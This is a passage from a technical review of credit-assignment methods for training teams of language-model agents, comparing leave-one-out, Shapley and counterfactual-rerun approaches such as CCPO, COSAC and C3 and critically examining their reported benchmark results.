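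An ablation on MuSiQue tested marginal credit for each role separately and for both together. Accuracy was 47.00% without any marginal credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only, and 50.76% with both. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other, but the test set of 200 questions is too small to establish this. The separate gains amount to one or two questions each, and combining the two kinds of credit adds about four questions beyond the sum of those gains.

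Training changed the subagents' measured usefulness only slightly. The share of subagent calls with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Chance disagreements between the original and masked runs inflate both shares equally, so the difference between the shares is more informative, and it rose from about 5.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Even after training, more than four fifths of calls made no difference to the score.

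### CCPO and SEPO

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use a different counterfactual. Their team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, their method, CCPO, has the Solver answer the same question from scratch:

$$\text{credit}_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

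The Thinker gets 1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right, and −1 if the Solver alone is right and the team is wrong.

The paper proves that subtracting the solo score doesn't bias the gradient if the solo score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in that rollout. The solo run meets this condition because the Solver never sees the Thinker's text. SHARP's masked runs may not, because they can contain replies to the masked worker. *COSAC* points out that CCPO's shortcut suits a team of two but doesn't extend to longer chains in general.

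The credit signal is unbiased but can still be noisy. The paper shows that subtracting the solo score can reduce noise compared with using the raw team score, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. If the team answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the Solver alone does so 50% of the time, the variance of the team's score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Subtracting an independent solo score raises the variance to 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, while the average difference between a good and a bad message stays the same. Training would then need about twice as many rollouts for equally precise estimates. CCPO also passes the credit through a curve that limits extreme values. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the curve changes the size of the average signal on a question but not which messages get more credit.

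A useful counterfactual would share some of the rollout's random variation, so that subtracting it removes noise. SHARP's masked runs do this to some extent because they keep the planner's earlier text and the other workers' reports.

CCPO has no counterfactual for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer. The Solver's reward mixes the team score with its own solo score, and the weight on the team score depends on how much the Thinker has helped in the past. If the Thinker's average credit is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the team score gets 52% of the weight and the solo score 48%. If the update applies only to the Solver's answer in the team, the solo part is noise there too. If it also applies to the solo answer, the Solver gets extra practice at working alone, which could improve the team even if credit is divided no better.

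#### Mixed results

Li and colleagues trained the teams on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. The table gives accuracy in percent under GRPO.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
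| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

On MATH500, CCPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points with every model, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Across all the benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the large swings in its scores reflect few problems, and the loss of 12.5 points is five problems.

The MATH500 gains did not consistently appear under GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the probability of a whole response instead of single tokens. CCPO gained 1.4 points with Qwen2.5 1.5B but lost 2.6 with OLMo 3 7B, and it made almost no difference for a team that combined the two models. Li and colleagues report only one training run per setting and state that the compared methods did not use equal amounts of computation, because CCPO requires extra solo runs. They also acknowledge that their rule is not a full Shapley estimator.

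The CCPO paper reports a test of whether the Solver used the Thinker's text. Removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. The Thinker was therefore useful, but the paper reports no such test for teams trained with a shared reward, so it's unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful than a shared reward would have.

#### Letting the agents grade each other

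Their other method, SEPO, replaces the solo run with ratings that each agent gives its own contribution and its partner's. These ratings determine each agent's share of responsibility. The basic reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. SEPO then adjusts its size by 0.2 times the difference between the agent's share and its average share in the group. If the Thinker's share is 0.7 and its average is 0.5, it gets 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one.

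This adjustment is small compared with the basic reward, but normalisation can magnify it. If all the answers in a group are right, the basic reward is the same for every rollout and cancels out. Only the ratings then differ, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to the size of an ordinary advantage. On questions that the team always gets right, SEPO therefore trains agents entirely on their ratings of each other.

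Under GSPO, SEPO beat the shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, tied in six and lost in three. CCPO did slightly worse, with seven wins, three ties and five losses, and unlike SEPO it requires counterfactual runs. The differences are small and come from single training runs, so neither record establishes which method is better.

### Predicting the effect of each message

COSAC, the method in *COSAC*, avoids extra scoring altogether. For a team that acts in a fixed order, agent k's credit is the change in the team's expected reward when it acts:

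$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

Suppose the three-agent team starts with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. A finds a good document, which raises the chance to 90%. B then makes a mistake, which lowers it to 30%, and C corrects the mistake, which raises it to 100%. The credits are 0.1 for A, −0.6 for B and 0.7 for C. They add up to 0.2, the difference between the final score of 1 and the initial 0.8.

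This resembles a single row of the table of joining orders, with the agents joining in the order they act. But here A's document has value even before B joins, because the expected reward depends on what B and C are likely to do with it. As in COMA, the credit compares what each agent did with its usual behaviour.

COSAC estimates these expectations from a single batch of rollouts. It sorts each agent's outputs into a few categories, such as the multiple-choice answer it picked, and fits a regression that predicts the team's reward from those categories. It then has the agents generate alternative continuations and scores them with the regression. This requires generating more text, but not calling the grader again.

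The paper's coding experiment used a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, each a separately trained copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only the final program received a score, the fraction of tests it passed. Over ten programming tasks with three training runs each, the average score during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the shared reward. The paper calls this a 61% reduction in regret, the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell from 0.133 to 0.052.

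COSAC won four of the ten tasks, tied two and lost four. One task produced 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. The overall difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and the two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs. COSAC also used four times its default learning rate to compensate for its smaller advantages. These results suggest that COSAC may speed up learning on some tasks, but they don't show that the trained teams solve new problems better.

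### Has anyone trained on full Shapley values?

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* sets out how to do it for a team that produces a single answer. For a successful run, the trainer would replay the run up to the first message of a removed agent. The remaining agents would write new messages from there, while the removed one would stay silent or follow a fixed substitute. The scores of these coalitions give each agent's Shapley value φ, which the method then divides among the agent's k messages:

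$$r_t = \phi\left(\frac{1}{k} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar{s})\right)$$

A judge labels each message s = 1 if it advanced the agent's contribution, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it worked against it. With φ = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and three messages labelled 1, 0 and −1, the rewards are 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05, which add up to the agent's 0.3.

For failed runs, a judge instead looks for the first message that put the run off course, and the trainer teaches the model to prefer a better message in its place. The paper's reason is that the credits in a failed run must add up to zero and so offer little guidance. But individual credits can still be nonzero and show which agent caused the failure. Suppose B can solve a question alone, A makes no difference, and C always replaces B's right answer with a wrong one. The Shapley values are then 0 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.5 for C.

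The proposed search for the first error repeatedly halves the run, so a run of 32 messages needs only about five checks. This works only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong, yet the method is meant to reward agents that repair mistakes. If message 3 contains an error, message 6 repairs it and message 9 introduces another, the search may find message 9 instead of message 3, although message 9 may be the more useful one to correct.

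The paper is theoretical and leaves all experiments to future work. It claims that an agent earns almost no credit for duplicating another agent's work, which is true of leave-one-out credit but not of the Shapley value.

#### A team that pools its findings

At least one study has trained a team of language models using the full Shapley formula. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had four or eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model search a collection of documents for contradictory pairs. The team's answer included every pair that any member reported. It was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are right) with recall (the share of all contradictions found).

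Shapley values are easy to compute for this task. A coalition's score is the F1 of the pairs its members reported, so one run is enough to score all 16 coalitions of a four-agent team, or all 256 of an eight-agent team. However, the agents could read and cite each other's messages, so a coalition without agent A still includes findings that A's messages led to. The method partly corrects for this by passing half of each positive share to the agents whose messages the finding cites. An agent's final reward is a quarter team score and three quarters this adjusted share times the number of agents.

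The table gives results on held-out tasks, in percent, after 40 training steps.

| Reward | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Each agent's own score | 7.7 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Team score | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

Shapley credit clearly did better than the shared reward in both teams. Compared with no training, it improved the team of four considerably but raised the team of eight's F1 by only 0.6 points.

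He and colleagues attribute the higher precision to Shapley credit, which penalizes the agent that made each wrong claim. However, they also prove that reporting a pair raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For the untrained team of four, even a pair with a 6% chance of being right is worth reporting. Smaller coalitions tend to have a lower F1, so the threshold under Shapley credit should be lower still, which would encourage more doubtful claims. The improvement more likely comes from less noise in each agent's reward, and the citation rule may also have helped. None of the five alternatives in the main comparison was leave-one-out credit, so the result supports individual credit more than it supports averaging over coalitions.

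#### Several attempts by one model

Some researchers have applied Shapley values to several outputs of one model instead of several agents. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among candidate answers, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) divides a reward among attempts at the same problem to encourage different lines of reasoning. Under the second method, attempts that repeat a valid approach share the credit, while leave-one-out would give them none.

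*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley credit to train a model that issues several search actions at once. Across five independent training runs, the resulting models chose more valuable sets of actions than models trained with a shared reward or with each action's solo score. These methods can score a subset without rerunning a conversation, which is rarely possible when agents build on each other's work. HiveMind computes Shapley values for such a team, but uses them to choose which prompt to rewrite, not to train the model.

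### What the comparisons isolate

A fair test of a credit rule would change only the rule, but the comparisons against a shared reward all change other things to some degree.

| Method | Credit it computes | What else differs from the shared-reward baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Leave-one-out, by masking each worker | Twice the training time, and possibly the tool reward |
| CCPO | Leave-one-out for the Thinker only | Extra solo runs, and a partly solo reward for the Solver |
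| SEPO | Ratings by the agents | Extra text for the ratings |
| COSAC | Predicted effect of each output | More text generation, and a raised learning rate in the coding test |
| He and colleagues | Shapley values of the submitted findings | Credit for cited messages |

The main concern with SHARP is the extra computation. The researchers varied the share of workers for which they computed marginal credit. Computing it for all workers instead of none raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 47.00% to 50.76%, but increased the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. In that time, a trainer with a shared reward could have sampled nearly 16 rollouts per question instead of eight, which would also have reduced the noise, but the study did not test this. The trained team did use fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100, so with enough use it could save more computation than the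 extra training required.

The tool reward has a much smaller weight and probably matters less, but its effect is hard to isolate. The paper reports the same 47.00% for MATPO and for its own method without marginal credit, and it doesn't make clear whether the latter kept the tool reward.

*COSAC* compares its method with a shared reward using the same number of reward calls for each, but only on artificial teams whose members choose among four actions. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better, with a regret of 0.116 against COSAC's 0.125. With four, the two methods were nearly equal. With ten, COSAC had the lower regret, 0.102 against 0.125. The Thinker and Solver are a team of two, and the coding team has four members, so credit for each agent may not have been able to help them much.

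Results from video games also suggest that a strong shared-reward baseline is hard to beat. Zarov and colleagues note that PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, matched credit-assignment methods on the same StarCraft benchmarks when the agents shared weights and were trained only on the team's reward. SHARP's agents also share weights, so they have this advantage with or without marginal credit.

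A more informative experiment would train the same team with a shared reward, leave-one-out credit and Shapley credit, give each version the same total computation, and repeat every training run several times. With a team of three or four agents, the experiment could rerun every coalition, at least on short questions. The experiment would also need a task on which agents sometimes duplicate each other's work, because leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree most in those cases.

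## How well do credit scores match counterfactuals that were run?

Training results test credit scores only indirectly. Running the counterfactual is a more direct test. If a credit score implies that the team would have failed with a different message from retriever A, a researcher can substitute that message and check whether the team fails.

Researchers can rarely return a physical environment to an earlier state and rerun it with a different action, so in reinforcement learning they trained critics to predict the result instead. They usually had nothing to check an individual prediction against. In a team of language models, everything an agent reads may be text. A developer who has saved that text can go back to the moment before A's message, replace the message, and let solver B and checker C continue from there.

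In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a credit method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation) on such reruns. They also used reruns to check how well the same credit can be estimated with a trained critic or by removing an agent.

### Valuing one message against others

C3 treats a run as a series of decision points. At each one, a single agent reads some text and writes one message. The method works as follows:

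1. Run the team and save the trace, the full record of the run.
2. Return to a decision point and have the same agent write several alternative messages from exactly the same text.
3. Continue the run after each alternative, with the later agents writing new messages, and score the final answer. Do this one or more times per alternative and average the scores.
4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives.

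If alternative j has c continuations with an average score of Q̂, and C is the total number of continuations at that decision point, its credit is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{C-c_j}\sum_{k\neq j} c_k\,\hat Q_k$$

Suppose A writes four alternative messages, and the team continues from each one four times, getting 4, 3, 1 and 0 right answers. The average scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The baseline for the best message is the average of the other three, 0.33, so its credit is 0.67. The other credits are 0.33, −0.33 and −0.67.

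The reruns are valid only if the trace records everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' condition, "the trace is the state", requires that, for any message at a decision point, what follows has the same probabilities given the trace as given the complete state of the system. Their teams meet this condition because every prompt consists of a fixed template, the question and earlier messages. A random component, such as a search tool that returns varying results, is also acceptable if the rerun draws from the same distribution, although it adds noise. If B consults a private notes file that the trace leaves out, the reruns are no longer guaranteed to be valid.

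When the condition holds, C3's credit for a message is an unbiased estimate of how much better that message is than the agent's usual one. The credit is the difference between two average scores. The first is the message's own average, which is unbiased because each continuation is a fair sample of what the team would do after that message. The second is the average for the other alternatives. These are independent samples of what the agent might have written, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the score the team could expect before the agent wrote anything. The trainer has to fix the number of continuations in advance. If it stopped rerunning a message at the first success, for example, the message's average score would be too high on average.

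The Shapley value and leave-one-out measure the contribution of an agent's presence, while C3 compares one message with others the same agent might have written. Like COMA, C3 therefore gives zero credit to an agent whose alternatives all lead to equally good results, even if the team depends heavily on that agent. C3 observes the results of these alternatives, while COMA predicts them.

### Noise and the length of the chain

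A credit can be unbiased and still be too noisy to use. If a decision point has n alternatives with c continuations each, the variance of a credit is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,c}$$

where σ² is the variance of the score after a given message. The first term comes from the message's own continuations and the second from the baseline. When a message leads to a right answer half the time, σ² is 0.25, so with four alternatives and four continuations each, the standard error is about 0.29. The observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times what the formula predicts in six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points.

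The formula doesn't include the number of agents, but the credits at the start of long chains were unreliable. Chen and colleagues split each message's four continuations into two halves, ranked the four alternatives with each half, and correlated the rankings. This correlation, called split-half reliability, is 1 if the halves always agree and around 0 if they agree only by chance. They measured it for the first message in each workflow, using a 4-billion-parameter model without further training.

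| Workflow | Split-half reliability | Variance in the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

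The noise roughly doubled between the shortest and the longest chain, while the differences in value between messages shrank by a factor of about 25. The longest chain starts with a "Reader" that only restates the problem, and nine later agents can make up for a poor restatement. Its credits are unreliable mostly because the first message hardly affects the result. The team of two agents that took two turns each had much more reliable credits than the three-agent chain, even though it had more decision points, so length alone doesn't explain the differences in reliability.

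Small differences can still be worth learning, but measuring them takes a lot of computation. By the same formulas, the ten-agent chain would match the two-agent chain's reliability only if each half had roughly a hundred continuations per message instead of two. Later messages may matter more, but the test covered only the first one. Longer chains also divide a fixed budget among more decision points. If a trainer can run eight alternatives per question, a workflow with five decision points gets fewer than two for each, which leaves C3 with nothing to compare.

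### Agreement with an independent reference

Split-half reliability measures only how consistent C3's scores are with each other. As a separate check, Chen and colleagues ran 16 new continuations of each message at 100 decision points in the two-agent team and used the averages as a reference. With its own four continuations per message, C3 produced a ranking of the alternatives that had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, so four continuations were nearly as good as 16. The reference is noisy, so both figures probably understate the agreement with the true ranking.

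A critic trained on C3's rollouts from 400 other decision points predicted the average score from the context and a message, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference. Training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that the critic predicted poorly, but it doesn't show that all critics would. The critic was a small text encoder with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and a larger language model might predict better. Once trained, the critic also needs no continuations, while C3 needed 16 at every decision point. The agreement between C3 and the reference shows that C3's noise is manageable, but because both use the same procedure, comparing them can't detect an error they share, such as one caused by hidden state.

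### What removing an agent adds

Removing an agent changes what the later agents read. Chen and colleagues prove that if the later agents would normally see the agent's message word for word, the distributions of text they read with and without the agent barely overlap, unless the agent often writes nothing anyway. They define the ablation bias as the team's expected score with the agent minus its expected score with an empty message. This bias is at most the largest difference that a change in the text could make to the expected score, multiplied by the distance between the two distributions. Running more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the bias but does not reduce it.

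Calling this difference a "bias" is misleading unless the aim is to value a message. The difference is the value of having the agent, which is what leave-one-out credit is supposed to measure. It is the same for every alternative at a decision point, so it doesn't change their order, but it matters when comparing credits between agents or between decision points.

The proposition is therefore a weaker objection than it seems to CCPO, the method from Li and colleagues that subtracts the Solver's solo score. The Thinker writes first, so all its messages on a question have the same bias. GRPO cancels this bias when it subtracts the group's average, but the noise in the solo score remains.

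To measure the bias, Chen and colleagues removed the first agent's message on 150 mathematics questions in the three-agent team. The absolute difference in score averaged about 0.16. Some of that is chance, since an average of 16 runs can easily be off by 0.1. Removing the message of this agent, the "Reasoner", raised the score on some questions and lowered it on others. On the 75 questions where the choice of message affected the final answer most, removal lowered the score by only about 0.01 on average, although it raised or lowered the score by 0.1 or more on many individual questions. Deleting the message and replacing it with a neutral placeholder gave similar results.

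Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, removed single messages from pools of five and reran the model that reads them and gives the final answer. In one engineering problem about rolling metal, all five messages proposed wrong answers. One gave a formula that leads to the right answer, 7.00 mm, but stated 1.73 mm. The final answer was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages and in none of 20 runs without that message. When a different message was removed, the final answer was right in 19 of 20 runs. A grader that checked each message's own answer would have given these two messages the same score. C3 would instead test whether the same agents could have written something better.

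### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with C3's credits. For each problem, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions for each plan. This takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 for two limits on message length.

| Method | 512 tokens (average of five training runs) | 2,048 tokens (one training run) |
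|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| One score for the whole run (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

With the short limit, C3 led MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08). Its leads on the other three benchmarks were between 0.1 and 2.7 points and could be due to chance. With the longer limit, its lead on MATH500 shrank to half a point, measured against a version of MAGRPO saved before that method's training collapsed.

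Before any training, the team scored 88.5% with the longer limit, more than C3's team reached after training with the shorter one. Much of the 8.28-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens rather than from better mathematics. Across four benchmarks with the longer limit, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points, and MAPPO improved on it by 1.2. C3's largest gain among the four was 5.3 points on AMC23, or about two of its 40 problems.

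C3 saved computation, using 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO with the longer limit. But the study included no team trained with leave-one-out or Shapley credit, so it doesn't show whether assigning credit to messages works better than assigning it to agents.

### Asking a model to imagine the absence

Reruns use tokens, so some researchers have instead tried asking a language model what would have happened. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, applied this idea to debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After the debate, their method asks the remaining agents to rethink the question "by disregarding the response from Agent" X, and compares the new answers with the old ones. This adds one short round per agent instead of a new debate.

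The researchers compared imagined removals with real ones in debates of three to five agents, most of them running on GPT-3.5, on mathematics, general knowledge and biographies. They conclude that the two generally match, but the published figures show a weaker match than that suggests. Removing a strong agent changed the debate's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points over nine settings. The imagined removal was off by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 5.1 for simply predicting no change. The method did better for a weak agent, with an average error of 1.6 points for a real change of 4.1. In 14 of the 18 settings, the imagined and real removals moved accuracy in the same direction.

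Cui and colleagues also point out that the differences between the two methods fall within their "limits of agreement". These limits are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, so most differences would fall inside them even if the methods disagreed badly.

Like masking, an instruction to disregard an agent can't undo that agent's influence on the others, whose earlier answers may already repeat what it wrote.

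Lu and colleagues tested a related shortcut in *Agents that Matter*. They had an outside model predict whether each coalition would succeed and compared its predictions with real runs of the same coalitions. On PlanCraft, the crafting game, 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong. Most of the errors were predictions of success for teams that failed. Random variation in the real runs would cause errors in both directions, so it probably isn't the main explanation.

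Stronger judges did not predict the coalitions' success rates more accurately, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini in all four communication layouts. In the two layouts with an orchestrator, always guessing the average success rate would have been more accurate than any of the four judges. The judges still ranked the coalitions fairly well in the centralised layout, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but the correlations in the hybrid layout were close to zero. These results don't directly refute Cui and colleagues' method, because it asks the debaters themselves to answer again, but both methods rely on a model to ignore something it has read or imagine it absent.

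Models seem better at tracing what actually happened, since reruns confirmed most of the links tested in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

### Hidden state

Without a faithful rerun, a trace may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Chenchen Zhang proves this in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. In a concrete version of the proof, a retriever chooses between two archives by following a hint that the trace doesn't record. It chooses each archive half the time, and the team always succeeds. If the first archive always has the document and the second has it only when the hint points there, choosing the first raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the archives' roles are reversed, choosing the first lowers it by 50 points. The traces are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which case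 is true.

A trainer can avoid this problem by recording more. Chen and colleagues say a trace needs to include the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, the contents of any lasting memory, and the decisions about which agent acts next.

Software environments can often be restored as well. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through its tasks, rebuilt its working environment by repeating every earlier command in a fresh container, and continued from there. The rebuilt environment matched the original in 707 of 708 cases. A live website or another company's database would be much harder to restore.

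The same experiment shows why reusing old messages is risky. When another model took over early in a task, only 3% to 8% of the original agent's later steps came before the point where the new run diverged. Masking an agent in a finished run carries the same risk because it keeps the teammates' old messages. The evidence is indirect, because Gonuguntla swapped a single agent's model instead of removing a member of a team.

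### Noise in the replay itself

Even a complete trace does not make reruns repeatable. Gonuguntla also continued runs with the same model at temperature 0, which should have reproduced them. One model issued different commands from the original run in more than 90% of cases, and the other did so in about half. None of these 359 reruns changed the final result, but the agents solved at most 3% of the tasks, so a change was unlikely anyway.

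Such differences can start with rounding. Rounding varies with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order depends partly on which requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens in mathematics solutions. Each test compared the outcome after the original token with the outcome after an alternative. In the main test, an exact repeat from the model's saved internal state changed whether a credit was positive, zero or negative 15.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% when the model was given the earlier text as a new prompt. Software that makes the calculations independent of other requests eliminated both kinds of disagreement.

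Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors averaged about zero, so the errors should do little harm to training, which averages over many credits. They matter more when picking out the few most important tokens, because the two procedures often selected different ones. C3 is probably less exposed to the extra error from new prompts because it credits whole messages, which the next agent reads as part of a new prompt in the original run too.

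Noise is also a bigger problem when results are selected for being high. Yang and colleagues retested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful when first removed. Only 34 passed the new test, and the new effects averaged about a third of the original size. A developer who picks the agents or messages with the highest credits should expect a similar drop on a second measurement.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested how well credits measured by running counterfactuals agree with each other, using a single agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each of 172 decision points, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives, running 16 continuations of each, and then repeated everything with new random seeds. The two sets of credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. This is probably because most actions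 made little difference, so their ranking was largely chance, while a few large effects kept the ordinary correlation high. Even with 16 continuations per action, Zhang could distinguish only three of the 172 credits from zero.

The choice of comparison can also create false credit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that rerunning a failed run from an early step gives every later step another chance. If C made the decisive mistake, a new message from A may appear to fix the run only because C gets to try again. C3 avoids this by comparing reruns only with other reruns. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) also uses the same random numbers after each alternative, so luck affects both sides equally. This works when tools always return the same result or the trainer has saved their results.

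The simplest safeguard is to repeat some reruns without changing anything and report how often the result differs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that neither DoVer nor CausalFlow, two methods that rerun agents after a change, reports a measurement of how faithful its replays are.

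## Does the credit reach the contributions that made the answer correct?

Even when a developer knows the exact score of every coalition and what replaces a missing agent, the Shapley value and leave-one-out credit can miss the contributions that made an answer correct. Both are calculated from coalition scores, which show what each group could achieve but not how the team reached its answer.

### Redundant and indispensable agents

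Suppose two teams, each with two agents, answer a question correctly. In the first team, either agent could have answered alone. In the second, each agent holds half the necessary information.

| Team | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out credit (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both agents are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

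Leave-one-out credit distinguishes the two teams, although in the first it gives no agent credit for a right answer. The Shapley values are the same in both, so a developer who sees only those values can't tell whether the team would still answer correctly without a given agent.

With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of what an agent scores alone and what it adds to its teammate's score. Those two numbers are 1 and 0 in the first team and 0 and 1 in the second, so the average is 1/2 in both and hides the difference. Reporting both numbers would keep the distinction without any extra runs. In a larger team, the developer could report an agent's average contribution separately for each number of teammates already present.

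Shapley and leave-one-out credit differ less when duplicate solutions still add some value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* assigns a combined value of log(1 + cm) to m solutions that follow the same line of reasoning, where c is a positive constant. With four such solutions and c = 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.40 and a leave-one-out credit of 0.22. The paper concludes that leave-one-out can underestimate the value of a discovery that several attempts share.

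*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* raises the same objection when two agents supply equivalent critical information and each receives zero credit. The objection is fair if the developer wants to know which agents supplied what the answer needed. But zero is correct if the developer wants to know whether the team can spare one particular agent. Adding the two zeros would be misleading, because the team can spare either agent but not both.

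### The solution that was used

Suppose two solvers, B1 and B2, each produce a correct solution. A third agent, which is always present, writes the final answer. It reads B1's solution first and submits it without opening B2's. Either solver would have been enough, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2 and leave-one-out gives each 0. The credits would be the same if the writer had opened B2's solution instead.

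The coalition scores are the same whichever solution the writer used, so any rule that uses only those scores, however it averages them, must give the same credits in both cases. The symmetry axiom also requires B1 and B2 to get equal credit, because they are interchangeable in v.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Research on actual causation studies which events caused an outcome in a case that occurred. Under its simplest test, the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test, which is the same test that leave-one-out applies to agents.

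Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a broader definition, which also applies the but-for test after hypothetical changes to other facts. They define an event's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. When either of two agents is enough, the outcome depends on one of them only after the other is removed, so k = 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. When both are needed, k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility distinguishes redundant agents from indispensable ones.

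For pre-emption, the result depends on what the model includes. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy gets 0. Suzy gets 1, because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still failed to hit. Chockler and Halpern concede that this scenario may be unreasonable, given Billy's perfect aim. Ruling it out lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2 but leaves Billy's at 0. Similarly, B1 would get 1 or 1/2 and the ignored B2 would get 0.

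A developer needs information about the run itself to make this distinction. SLIC, the algorithm from *Semantic Cooperative Games*, gets this information by reading the run's trace. In one of the paper's examples, agent A states a background fact, B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites that evidence, and D summarises A's and B's statements. E writes the scored answer directly from B's evidence. SLIC gives B and E half the credit each and the others none.

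Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply a similar idea to accidents caused by teams of machines and language models. Their system first checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and helped bring about the outcome, which rules out pre-empted commands. It then grades the rest much as Chockler and Halpern do. It also reruns the events without each reported cause to confirm that the risk of the outcome falls. As with the reruns discussed earlier, incomplete records or unpredictable components make this check less reliable.

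Du and Chen point out that degrees of responsibility are not shares. Two indispensable agents have degrees that add up to 2, so the degrees cannot serve directly as payments from a fixed budget. This doesn't matter when the degrees are used to explain an answer.

### Right and wrong votes

Some teams have every agent answer separately and then take a vote. Suppose eleven agents vote, and a coalition is right only if it contains more right votes than wrong ones. The table gives each voter's credit for several results.

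| Right–wrong votes | Voter | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | Right | 0 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
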